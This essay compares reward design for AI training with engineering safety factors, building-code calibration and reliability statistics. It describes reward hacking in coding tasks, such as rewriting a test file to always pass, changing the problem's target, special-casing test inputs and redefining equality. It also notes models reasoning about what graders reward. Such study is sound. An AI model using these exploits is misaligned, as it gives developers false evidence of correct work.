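# Safety factors and robust control as precedents for reward design

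## Reward functions and the two standards for judging them

A reward function is a rule that assigns a numerical score to a learning system's behaviour. Developers train game-playing programs, robots and large language models by adjusting them to earn higher scores. The score rarely measures exactly what the developers want, so they have to decide how much error a reward function can contain and still be usable.

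Other branches of engineering faced similar decisions long before machine learning. Structural engineers make a beam stronger than its expected load requires by a set ratio, called the safety factor. Control engineers, who design the feedback systems that keep an aircraft or a chemical reactor steady, work out how far the aircraft or reactor can differ from their model of it before the feedback does harm. Programmers of flight software test most heavily where a failure would kill people. Each practice involves choosing whether a design must survive the worst conditions that could occur or those it will probably meet. Reward designers face the same choice, but they also have a problem that bridge designers don't, because training selects the behaviours that score highest, and some of those may score highly because the score is wrong.

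### How a reward trains a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by scoring the actions it chooses. The policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the text the model produces. In each round of training, the model produces several outputs, the reward function scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make outputs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

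Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write this update down for a simplified policy. Each output y has a logit, a number that sets its probability. If the outputs share no features, the logit of y changes during training at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy currently gives to y, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward. An output that the policy almost never produces therefore gets almost no push, however high its reward. The formula also has no term for how an output earned its score.

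Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list three sources of scores in current language-model training. People may compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Another AI system may make the comparisons instead, or a program may check the answer directly, for instance by running tests on code. All three produce a proxy reward, the score used in training, which stands in for the true reward. The true reward would measure exactly what the designers want, but they usually cannot compute it. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the policy before reward training.

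Programming is a convenient example because the proxy is explicit. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup. Developers take a public code repository as it stood before a known bug fix, give the agent (a language model that can read and edit files) a description of the bug, and then run tests that failed before the known fix and passed after it. Passing these tests is a proxy for the real aim, a correct repair. An agent can also pass by deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success signal. These are exploits, behaviours that the proxy reward scores too highly, and a policy that earns its high score through them is reward hacking. Training reinforces an exploit just as it would a genuine repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) attributes the gap between passing the tests and repairing the bug correctly to the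 fact that tests check the finished patch and give no information about whether the agent produced it by legitimate means.

### An editable test, judged by both standards

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small version of this problem in which the true reward is easy to compute. The model must combine a given set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file, solution.py, holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer. A second file, test.py, checks the answer. The model may rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if test.py returns "True" without an error. The true reward, which the experimenters keep out of training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. With the numbers 2, 3 and 7 and the target 13, the scores are as follows.

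| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 2 × 3 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes 2 + 3 + 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the target to 12 and writes 2 + 3 + 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrites test.py so that it always returns "True" | 1 | 0 |

Under the worst-case standard, a reward is adequate only if no behaviour available to the learner scores well while being bad. Either of the last two rows is enough to make the editable test fail this standard, however rarely a model would think of the behaviour described there.

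The typical-case standard counts a reward as adequate if it ranks the behaviours that occur in training well enough to produce an acceptable policy. Checking this requires training runs. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on the proxy reward. Six got better at the arithmetic and did not learn to cheat, so the reward meets the standard for those six. The other two learned to exploit it, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated on about 60% of problems by changing the target.

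The verdict can also change while the reward stays the same. In a second experiment, the same team first trained the models that had stayed honest on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats that the test had missed. After reward training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on more than 96% of problems, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. A typical-case verdict therefore applies to a reward together with a starting policy and a course of training, and a developer who changes the starting policy has to establish the verdict again.

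Worst-case verdicts also depend on which behaviours are open to the learner. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted the written specification, so any pass was a cheat. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but also somewhat reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left other exploits, such as special-casing the inputs or redefining the equality operator so that every comparison returned true. Locking test.py would likewise fix one row of the table, but the movable target would remain.

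Something close to both standards can be measured on realistic programming tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models write patches that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. One attacking model succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and a stronger one on 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. These patches came from a different collection of tasks, so the gap between this figure and the attackers' success rates is only indicative. The difference between the two attackers is more informative because they faced the same tests. It shows that such an audit gives a lower bound on the number of exploits, which a better attacker can raise.

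### How strict each standard is

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the worst case a very demanding formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

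Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot's choices involve no chance, but it is if they can be random. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and has a true reward of 1. Cleaning the attic and kitchen with probability 0.9, and nothing otherwise, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true reward of 1.8.

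Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The argument is short for policies that can randomise at the start. Suppose that two non-constant rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and consider mixtures of the best policy and the worst. Under each reward, any other policy π has the same value as some mixture. If that mixture is different for the two rewards, then a mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts the supposition.

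The paper that proposes this definition calls it "arguably too strict". The definition counts behaviours that score badly on the reward function but would in fact be excellent, and training is unlikely to find these. A robot learning to wash dishes will not discover a solution to climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that such a restrictive definition is of little use and calls for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. A worst-case standard with such a threshold forbids only behaviour that is bad outright. The editable test fails even this milder standard, so the strictness of the theorem does not explain its failure.

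For the typical case, Shang and colleagues prove a guarantee with a time limit. Let the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of outputs Z, by at most Δ. Let B be the greatest length of the feature vectors that describe outputs to the policy, and let training run for time T. If the starting policy gives Z a total probability of no more than

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

then training on the proxy gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward: the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of outputs differ by at most ε. With Δ and B equal to 1 and ε at 0.01, the permitted probability is about 9 in 10 million for T = 1 and about 4 in 100 billion for T = 2. So rarity does protect a flawed reward, but each extra unit of training demands exploits some 22,000 times rarer. The proof covers a linear policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and it gives a sufficient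 condition, so real training may tolerate more than the formula allows. Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. If a mediocre output is much more probable at the start than the best one, scoring the mediocre output too low can keep training from stalling on it.

Whether good typical behaviour is enough depends on how much harm the exceptions do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much and developers can retrain the system before serious damage builds up. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before retraining incorporates new data, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, relative to a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The average loss per decision then shrinks as T grows, so average performance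 is the right thing to measure. The argument is heuristic for neural networks and assumes a good objective, so it does not justify using a reward whose errors nobody notices. Christiano grants that a world of low-stakes decisions could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

The choice of standard also depends on how reward affects a learner, which is disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target* holds that reward shapes the computations inside a network and that the trained agent will not primarily value the reward itself. If so, exploits that training never samples would be much less worrying. By contrast, OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that behaviour alone may not settle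 the dispute, because a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the task whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

People who work on AI safety often assume that whatever can go wrong will. The post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for making this assumption and suggests that people tend to conflate them.

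Only one of the two standards requires a real adversary. If ten clever people vet a hostile AI's proposals, the AI will probably find a harmful one that they miss. Even if harmful proposals are a tiny share of all possible proposals, the AI is selecting for them. A critic would have to show that nothing is selecting for harmful proposals, or that such proposals do not exist or are too hard to find.

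Most of the available options may also be bad. A process that doesn't favor bad options will then probably still pick one, and the risk depends on how common they are. The post's example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters. It doesn't favor dangerous models, so if half the models it might find are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is a half. The author admits confusing this case with the adversarial one until the day before writing the post.

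Cryptographers assume that someone is eavesdropping on every line because a method that defeats an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. They assume this adversary, who need not exist, in order to solve the problem in general.

The post's other reasons apply even without an adversary. Effort makes the most difference when the outcome could go either way, so someone who thinks disaster is unlikely has reason to work on cases worse than they expect. Many improbable failures can add up, so a hundred independent ones, each with a 1% chance, give a 63% chance of at least one. People also plan too optimistically. Mary Phuong, whom the post credits, sorts the reasons by asking when one should believe that things will go badly and when one should only concentrate on the cases where they do.

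Software engineers reason from the worst case even though few of their users wish them harm. In the discussion under the Alignment Forum copy of the post, John Wentworth gives several reasons. Users are trying to get something, and optimisation tends to end up in corner cases. In linear programming, which maximises a quantity within fixed limits, the maximum almost always lies at a literal corner of the permitted region. Users who are odd in one way are often odd in others, so strange combinations turn up more often than a simple estimate suggests. Engineers also want interfaces without surprising errors, and they want to catch failures that nobody has thought of. Finally, systems depend on many parts working at once. Wentworth worked at a mortgage company whose product relied on a dozen outside services. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the rest, all twelve work together only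 54% of the time.

The point about corner cases describes reward training better than the model of a hostile AI or a random draw does. The training update reinforces outputs with high proxy scores whether or not they are harmful, and in the Countdown task the exploits earn the maximum score. How soon training reaches them depends on how often the policy already produces them, so their frequency matters as well as their existence. If a learner starts to reason about its grader and look for exploits, the adversarial argument applies in full.

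Other commenters on the post raised a drawback of worst-case standards. A design that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, because an average cannot be lower than the minimum. In machine learning, though, even the best achievable worst case is usually unacceptable. One commenter pointed to a compromise from web services, whose operators require good performance in a stated percentage of cases.

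### An early attempt to borrow from safety engineering

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) tried to bring established safety practice into machine learning before reward-trained language models were in wide use. They define safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the uncertainty about them that comes from missing knowledge. An outcome counts as harmful only if its severity passes some threshold. The definition covers surgical robots and loan decisions but mostly excludes spam filters and advertising, for which they accept good average performance.

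From earlier work by Möller and Hansson they take four strategies:

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard, as when an airship's builders do without hydrogen. For machine learning the authors propose models that people can interpret and inputs that actually cause the outcome.
- Safety reserves add strength beyond the expected need, either as a ratio (a safety factor) or as a difference (a safety margin).
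- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it breaks down, as an electrical fuse does. A classifier can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings, lie outside the core design. The authors add open data and interfaces that guide inexperienced users.

Their version of a safety reserve is mathematical. Let θ stand for what the designer does not know about the conditions of use, such as how far the training data differ from the cases to come. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of a model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) the loss of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen. The designer then looks for the h that minimises one of two quantities:

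max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ), or max over θ of (R(h, θ) − R*(θ))

This is a minimax rule because it makes the worst case as mild as possible. The ratio and the difference can rank models differently. Suppose the best possible error rate is 1% on clean data and 20% on noisy data. Model A has error rates of 3% on clean data and 22% on noisy data, while model B has 1.5% and 30%. B is better by the ratio, because its error rate is never more than 1.5 times the best possible rate, while A's reaches 3 times. A is better by the difference, because its error rate is never more than 2 percentage points above the best possible rate, while B's reaches 10 points above.

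The minimax ratio is less like a structural safety factor than the shared name suggests. A beam's safety factor compares its strength with a load, and a higher number means more strength in reserve. The minimax ratio compares a model with a better-informed rival, so a lower number is better, and even the ideal value of 1 allows a high error rate if the problem is hard. The formula also treats θ as a fact about the world that does not depend on which h the designer picks. With a reward, the errors that matter change with the policy. For example, the editable test did no damage to the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but ruined it after a round of training on slightly tainted examples.

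## How building codes set safety factors

A structural engineer who gives a bridge a safety factor of 2 designs it to carry twice the largest load expected in use. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates numerical safety factors to the later nineteenth century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an engineering manual of 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

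For a long time engineers revised safety factors by experience. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, gives the example of reinforcing steel in Britain, where the factor was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939 the British Standards Institution, facing a wartime shortage of steel, lowered it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. Engineers found the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both after the war. These factors don't show how likely a failure is. Later code writers used probability theory to estimate that, and replaced the single factor with several.

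### From one factor to several

In a 1980 study published by the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell proposed new load factors for the national standard on building loads. They began with the weaknesses of the existing method, which capped the stress in a member at a fixed fraction of its strength. For common steel beams in bending, the cap was 0.66 of the yield strength (the stress at which steel starts to deform permanently), which gives a safety factor of about 1.5.

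Structures designed to the same cap on stress can differ in safety. Suppose engineers design two concrete roofs to the same cap and for the same snow load, one a heavy slab on beams and the other a light folded plate. They can calculate a roof's own weight much more precisely than they can predict snow. Most of the heavy roof's load is its own weight, so it is less likely to fail.

The cap can also mislead when one load offsets another. In the study's example, a structure's weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch (psi), and wind from one side pulls with 500 psi at one edge, leaving a net tension of 100 psi there. The material can withstand a tension of 200 psi, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, its pull grows to 600 psi, the net tension reaches 200 psi and the material fails. According to the study, others have attributed the failure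 of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this cause.

Their alternative, load and resistance factor design, applies a separate factor to each source of uncertainty. The engineer checks that

φRₙ ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … + γₖQₖ

Here Rₙ is the nominal resistance, the strength that a standard formula gives for a member with the specified dimensions and material. The resistance factor φ is less than 1 and allows for members that turn out weaker than the formula predicts. Each Q is a load effect, the force or bending moment that one kind of load produces in the member. Each γ is a load factor, usually greater than 1, that allows for that load being larger than expected. The main loads are dead load D (the weight of the building itself), live load L (people, furniture and goods), snow S, wind W and earthquake E.

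Suppose a beam carries a bending moment of 50 units from dead load and 100 from live load. With φ = 0.8 and the study's recommended load factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, the factored load is 1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 100 = 220. The nominal strength must then be at least 220 / 0.8 = 275, which is 1.83 times the unfactored load of 150. If the dead load is 100 and the live load 50, the required strength falls to 250, or 1.67 times the unfactored load, because less of the load is hard to predict.

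The structure with the offsetting loads also fails under the new method. Where wind acts against weight, the engineer must use 0.9D and 1.3W. The compression from weight falls to 360 psi, the pull from wind rises to 650 psi, and the resulting tension of 290 psi is well above what the material can bear.

American concrete designers already used an inequality of this form, with 0.9 for φ in bending, 1.4 for dead load and 1.7 for live load, but code committees had chosen the numbers more or less by judgement. In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), Galambos had argued for load factors as a compromise between a single safety factor, which implies that engineers can quantify nothing statistically, and a calculated probability of survival, which implies that they can quantify everything. Tests can show how much the strength of steel varies from batch to batch, but the effects of random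 construction errors, or of stresses that fabrication leaves in a member, may never be completely known. Load factors let engineers use the statistics they have and rely on judgement for the rest.

### The reliability index

To choose factors by probability, engineers need a measure of how safe a given design is. Let R be a member's actual strength and Q the actual load effect on it, both uncertain. The member fails if R is less than Q. If the two have means μ_R and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_R and σ_Q, and vary independently, the reliability index is

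β = (μ_R − μ_Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

β is the average margin between strength and load, measured in standard deviations of that margin. If strength and load also follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose strength averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and load averages 110 with a standard deviation of 22. The average margin is 90 and its standard deviation is √(400 + 484), or 29.7. The index is therefore 3.03 and the failure probability about 0.12%. If the standard deviation of the load doubles to 44 and nothing else changes, the safety factor, as the ratio of average strength to average load, is still 200 / 110 = 1.82. But the index drops to 1.86 and the failure probability rises to about 3%. To restore the original index, the engineer would have to raise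 the average strength to about 256, which gives a safety factor of 2.33.

The failure probability depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions. If strength and load keep their original means and standard deviations but are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the bell curve, the probability is about 0.29% instead of 0.12%. Hansson explains that there are often too few data on materials to tell which distribution is right, since the candidates nearly agree in the middle and differ greatly in the tails, where failures occur. The National Bureau of Standards study therefore treats such figures as "notional" probabilities, useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how many buildings will fall down.

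The simple formula also gives different results when the same failure is described in different ways. For a single steel beam in the study, the index was 3.97 when the failure condition was written in terms of bending strength and 4.28 when it was written in terms of stress. The study solved this by scaling each variable by its standard deviation and measuring the shortest distance from average conditions to the boundary between survival and failure. This distance doesn't depend on how the condition is written. For the same beam, it was 5.14 with an allowance for the shape of each distribution.

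### Calibration to accepted buildings

The four authors calculated the index for members that satisfied the codes of the time, assuming that the profession was content with those designs, rather than trying to work out from first principles how often a building may fail. They needed statistics for every load and material. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.10 for dead load, 0.25 for the largest live load in 50 years, 0.37 for the largest wind load and more than 1 for earthquakes.

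Existing practice was quite uneven. Under dead and live load, typical steel beams had a reliability index of about 2.5 and concrete beams about 2.8. A typical brick wall in compression had an index of 7.4 if someone had inspected the workmanship and 4.7 if not. Members that mainly resisted wind had an index near 2. Steel beams designed for earthquakes had an index of about 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles.

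The authors used these results to choose target indices for a 50-year period, and then chose load factors to match. Each failure probability below is Φ(−β), where β is the target index.

| Loads acting together | Target index | Notional failure probability | Recommended factored load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead and live | 3.0 | 0.13% | 1.2D + 1.6L |
| Dead, live and wind | 2.5 | 0.6% | 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L |
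| Dead, live and earthquake | 1.75 | 4% | 1.2D + 1.5E + 0.5L |

If the table is taken literally, the accepted failure probability for earthquakes is about 30 times that for ordinary use. The National Bureau of Standards study does not defend that ratio. It kept the lower targets because buildings did not seem to be having problems, and it suggested that the calculation might have left out helpful effects, such as walls and neighbouring members taking some of the load. It left the profession four options: show that the wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, show that ordinary buildings were stronger than they needed to be, justify the difference, or raise the factors.

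The load factors themselves came from a fitting procedure. For each load situation i, the authors calculated the nominal strength that would meet the target exactly, and the nominal strength that a proposed set of factors would require. They looked for factors that minimised

Σ pᵢ (strength needed for the target − strength required by the factors)²

where pᵢ is a weight for how common the situation is. The weights were best estimates, without extensive data behind them. Squaring the difference penalises a member that is too strong as much as one that is too weak.

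The authors then adjusted the results to suit professional opinion. A dead-load factor of about 1.1 fitted best, but they doubted that engineers would accept a factor that low and set it at 1.2. For live load, 1.6 and 1.7 both worked, and they chose 1.6 to give the committees for steel, concrete and other materials more freedom in choosing φ. For steel beams alone, the best live-load factor would have been 2.10, with a φ of 0.96. A single set of load factors for all materials is easier to use but leaves some variation in safety. Calibration follows the typical-case standard in this respect because, as Teichgräber points out, designs of this kind reach the target only on average across the structures that a code covers.

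The procedure depends on past designs having been good enough. Galambos had already argued this for the American steel specification, first issued in 1921, citing "the lack of any serious and consistent complaints". Half a century of standing buildings is good evidence that the designs were safe enough, but much weaker evidence of how large their reserves of strength were. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that engineers generally do not know the real reserves, since most structures never collapse.

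Some of that reserve may lie outside the safety factors. Teichgräber examines what engineers call hidden safety, the extra strength that results when a code's standard formulas overestimate a load. An engineer who replaces such a formula with a more accurate model but keeps the old factors loses this extra strength. Safety factors are therefore valid only with the calculation method for which a committee calibrated them.

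### Rare loads and unlikely coincidences

Building codes combine the worst-case and typical-case standards. They require structures to resist rare loads, but these loads are well below the worst that could happen. The American design values for wind speed and ground snow had a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Over 50 independent years, the chance of at least one exceedance is 64%, so a load factor is needed to cover loads above the design value. Actual loads can exceed even the factored load. The National Bureau of Standards study calls absolute reliability "an unattainable goal" and aims for an acceptably small probability of failure.

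Codes require a smaller margin for several rare loads occurring together. The study relies on Turkstra's rule, which assumes that the largest combined load occurs when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at their everyday values. For a building under dead, live and wind load, the engineer checks the greatest live load with ordinary wind, and the greatest wind with ordinary live load. The live-load factor therefore drops from 1.6 to 0.5 when wind is the main load.

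If the beam with a dead load of 50 and a live load of 100 also carries a wind load of 60, applying the full factor to every load gives a total of 60 + 160 + 78 = 298. Under the recommended combinations, the larger of the two totals is 220, from dead and live load. Designing for simultaneous maxima would therefore require about 35% more strength. Older codes made a similar but cruder allowance by letting engineers raise the permitted stress by a third when wind was included.

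Turkstra's rule underestimates the combined load when two loads have a real chance of peaking together. It was accepted because other research had found it a good approximation in many practical cases, and because structures often fail when a single load becomes extreme. The rule would work poorly if something caused the loads to peak together.

Codes also become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, much as software standards do with their assurance levels. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) compares the targets in several standards. The American standard ASCE 7-10 sorts buildings into four categories by the number of people at risk. For loads other than earthquakes, its one-year target index rises from 3.7 in the lowest category to 4.4 in the highest. For structures with medium consequences, the European standard EN 1990 recommends an index of 3.8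 over 50 years or 4.7 over one year, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 7 in 100,000 and 1.3 in a million. The two targets are roughly equivalent, because the annual probability added up over 50 independent years nearly equals the 50-year figure.

The European target can't be compared directly with the American 3.0 of 1980, because an index depends on the probability models used to calculate it. The European target looks about 19 times as strict, but the international standard ISO 2394 warns against reading a failure probability apart from its models. Setting a target also doesn't guarantee that structures will meet it. When Nadolski and colleagues tested the factors recommended with EN 1990 on steel members in Central European conditions, the resulting reliability was lower than the standard's target.

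### Hazards without a probability

Even if a committee can derive safety factors from probabilities, engineers may have reason to keep the factors instead of working with the probabilities directly. Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of how a structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, but Hansson argues that they can't do this for the other three, since a calculation can hardly include an accurate correction for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

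Hansson gives the example of a ship that its builder believes to be unsinkable. According to a risk analysis, the ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster.

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, use this distinction to interpret 24 principles from the safety literature, including the safety reserves that Varshney and Alemzadeh later borrowed for machine learning. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic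 assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications it cannot provide an objective probability of failure. They hold that engineers need safety factors to protect against dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

The opposing view is that probabilities can also represent ignorance. In *Reliability based structural design* (2014), Vrouwenvelder argues that a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle be able to deal with all the uncertainties involved, but concedes that engineers in practice still use other safety concepts, such as designing for robustness.

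The 1980 study partly did this. For ordinary steel beams, it combined coefficients of variation of 0.06 for errors in the strength formula, 0.10 for the material and 0.05 for fabrication, giving a total of √(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.13. The calculation can include errors in a known formula because engineers can test beams and compare the results with the prediction. They have no such data for a way of failing that nobody has thought of, so any number for it would be a guess.

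Human error is a familiar cause of failure, but Nadolski and colleagues note that the target reliabilities in codes do not account for it. In 1993, as the European codes were being introduced, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that gross error in design or construction is the greatest risk to the public and that too much emphasis on safety factors obscures this risk. A safety factor does give some protection against error. If a member has an average strength of 200 and carries an average load of 110, it can lose 45% of its strength to a mistake before the average load exceeds what is left.

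This disagreement is less urgent than it sounds because codes calibrate new factors to past practice. If the old factors covered some mistakes and unknown hazards, new factors that keep the same average strength will still cover them. That protection is at risk when someone sees a high calculated index, concludes that the structure is stronger than it needs to be and reduces its strength. Doorn and Hansson have the stronger argument here, because the index does not measure how much of the reserve was protecting against things the calculation leaves out.

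### Conditions for calibrating a reward

To give a reward function a calibrated margin, a developer would need counterparts for load and strength. Errors in the proxy reward could be the load, and the gap between the scores two answers deserve could be the strength. If a good answer deserves 4 points more than a bad one, training will favour the bad answer once the reward overrates it by more than 4 points relative to the good one.

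The developer would next need to measure how the errors are distributed, for instance by having people carefully re-score a sample of outputs. An index of 3.0 corresponds to about one failure in 740 cases, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none. Structural engineers have the same problem with rare storms, and they extrapolate from long records of yearly maxima. Extrapolation is harder to justify for exploits, which need not be extreme versions of ordinary errors. In the Countdown task, rewriting the test file raises a wrong answer's score from the lowest possible to the highest in one step. The measured frequency of exploits also depends on who or what is searching for them, as the gap between Rajan's two attacking models showed.

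Calibration also requires a record of designs that people have accepted. The American steel specification had been in use for about 50 years when Galambos appealed to its reputation. Reward functions have no comparable history, and a record from one model may not apply to the next, or even to the same model after further training, as the Countdown experiments showed. A lack of complaints is also weaker evidence that a reward function works, because a program that cheats to pass a test looks like a success, whereas people notice when a building collapses.

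Finally, the calculation treats the load as independent of the design. This holds for snow, which falls no more heavily on a weak roof than on a strong one. The assumption sometimes fails even in ordinary engineering, and Hansson cites evidence that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. It routinely fails for a reward function, because training increases the frequency of outputs that the function scores too highly. Error rates measured on the starting policy don't account for this change in load.

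## What optimisation does to a reward's margin of error

A reward function's errors affect the final policy only after selection, and the simplest kind of selection is best-of-n sampling. A model produces n outputs for one prompt, and the developer scores them with the proxy reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, so the statistics of the largest of n random numbers are enough to show what selection does to the reward's margin of error.

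### The largest of many errors

Suppose that an output's error, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward, is normally distributed with a mean of zero, and that a developer allows a margin of three standard deviations (a reliability index of 3). The error of one random output has a 0.135% chance of exceeding the margin. With 1,000 independent outputs, the chance that at least one error exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%.

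Beyond that point the largest error grows slowly. The chance that a normal error exceeds z standard deviations shrinks roughly as exp(−z²/2). Among n outputs, about one exceeds z when n · exp(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 ln n). An argument that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, apply to rewards turns this estimate into an upper limit. For errors with standard deviation σ and any positive number t,

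exp(t · E[max]) ≤ E[exp(t · max)] ≤ n · exp(t²σ²/2)

where E[max] is the average size of the largest error. The first step holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the largest of n positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the t that gives the tightest limit leads to E[max] ≤ σ√(2 ln n). For 1,000 outputs the limit is 3.7 standard deviations and the actual average is 3.2. For a million outputs the two figures are 5.3 and 4.9.

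A fixed margin can cover growth this slow. To bring the chance that any error among 1,000 outputs exceeds the margin back to 0.135%, the developer needs a margin of 4.7 standard deviations instead of 3. For a million outputs, a margin of just under 6 is enough.

Selection also favours outputs that are good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if true reward and error are independent and normal, a high score divides between them in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 outputs scores about 4.6 above average, of which 2.3 is true reward and 2.3 is error. That output is still much better than a random one, and selecting from more outputs would yield a better one.

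### Errors with heavy tails

For some other error distributions, the margin has to grow much more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, from heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One error in 1,000 then exceeds 10, and one in a million exceeds 100. A margin that protects against the error of a single output therefore has to become ten times as large to give the same protection across 1,000 outputs, compared with about 1.6 times as large for normal errors.

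Heavy-tailed errors can also cancel the benefit of selecting outputs for a high proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues consider outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, where the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of these outputs returns to the average for unselected outputs, because extreme errors are much more common than extreme true rewards and so account for nearly all very high scores. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors' tail is thin enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead rises without limit.

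Thin tails aren't enough if the size of the errors depends on the true reward. In another of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward function scores every output perfectly except those with a true reward between −1 and 1. Its errors on these middling outputs are normally distributed with a wide spread, and they average zero at every level of true reward. Under strong selection, nearly all the highest scores go to middling outputs, so the selected output's true reward almost never exceeds 1.

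The same team examined Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. Its scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. A search for the highest-scoring token sequences reached only about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although 16,000 samples are too few to show much about behaviour that occurs once in a million outputs.

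Safety depends on how the upper tail of reward scores for bad outputs compares with the tail for good ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines selection among outputs that have already passed an imperfect safety filter. Selection makes unsafe winners more common when the reward scores of the unsafe outputs that pass the filter have a sufficiently favourable upper tail. In a control where safe and unsafe outputs had equal tails, the share of unsafe winners fell to zero by 32 candidates.

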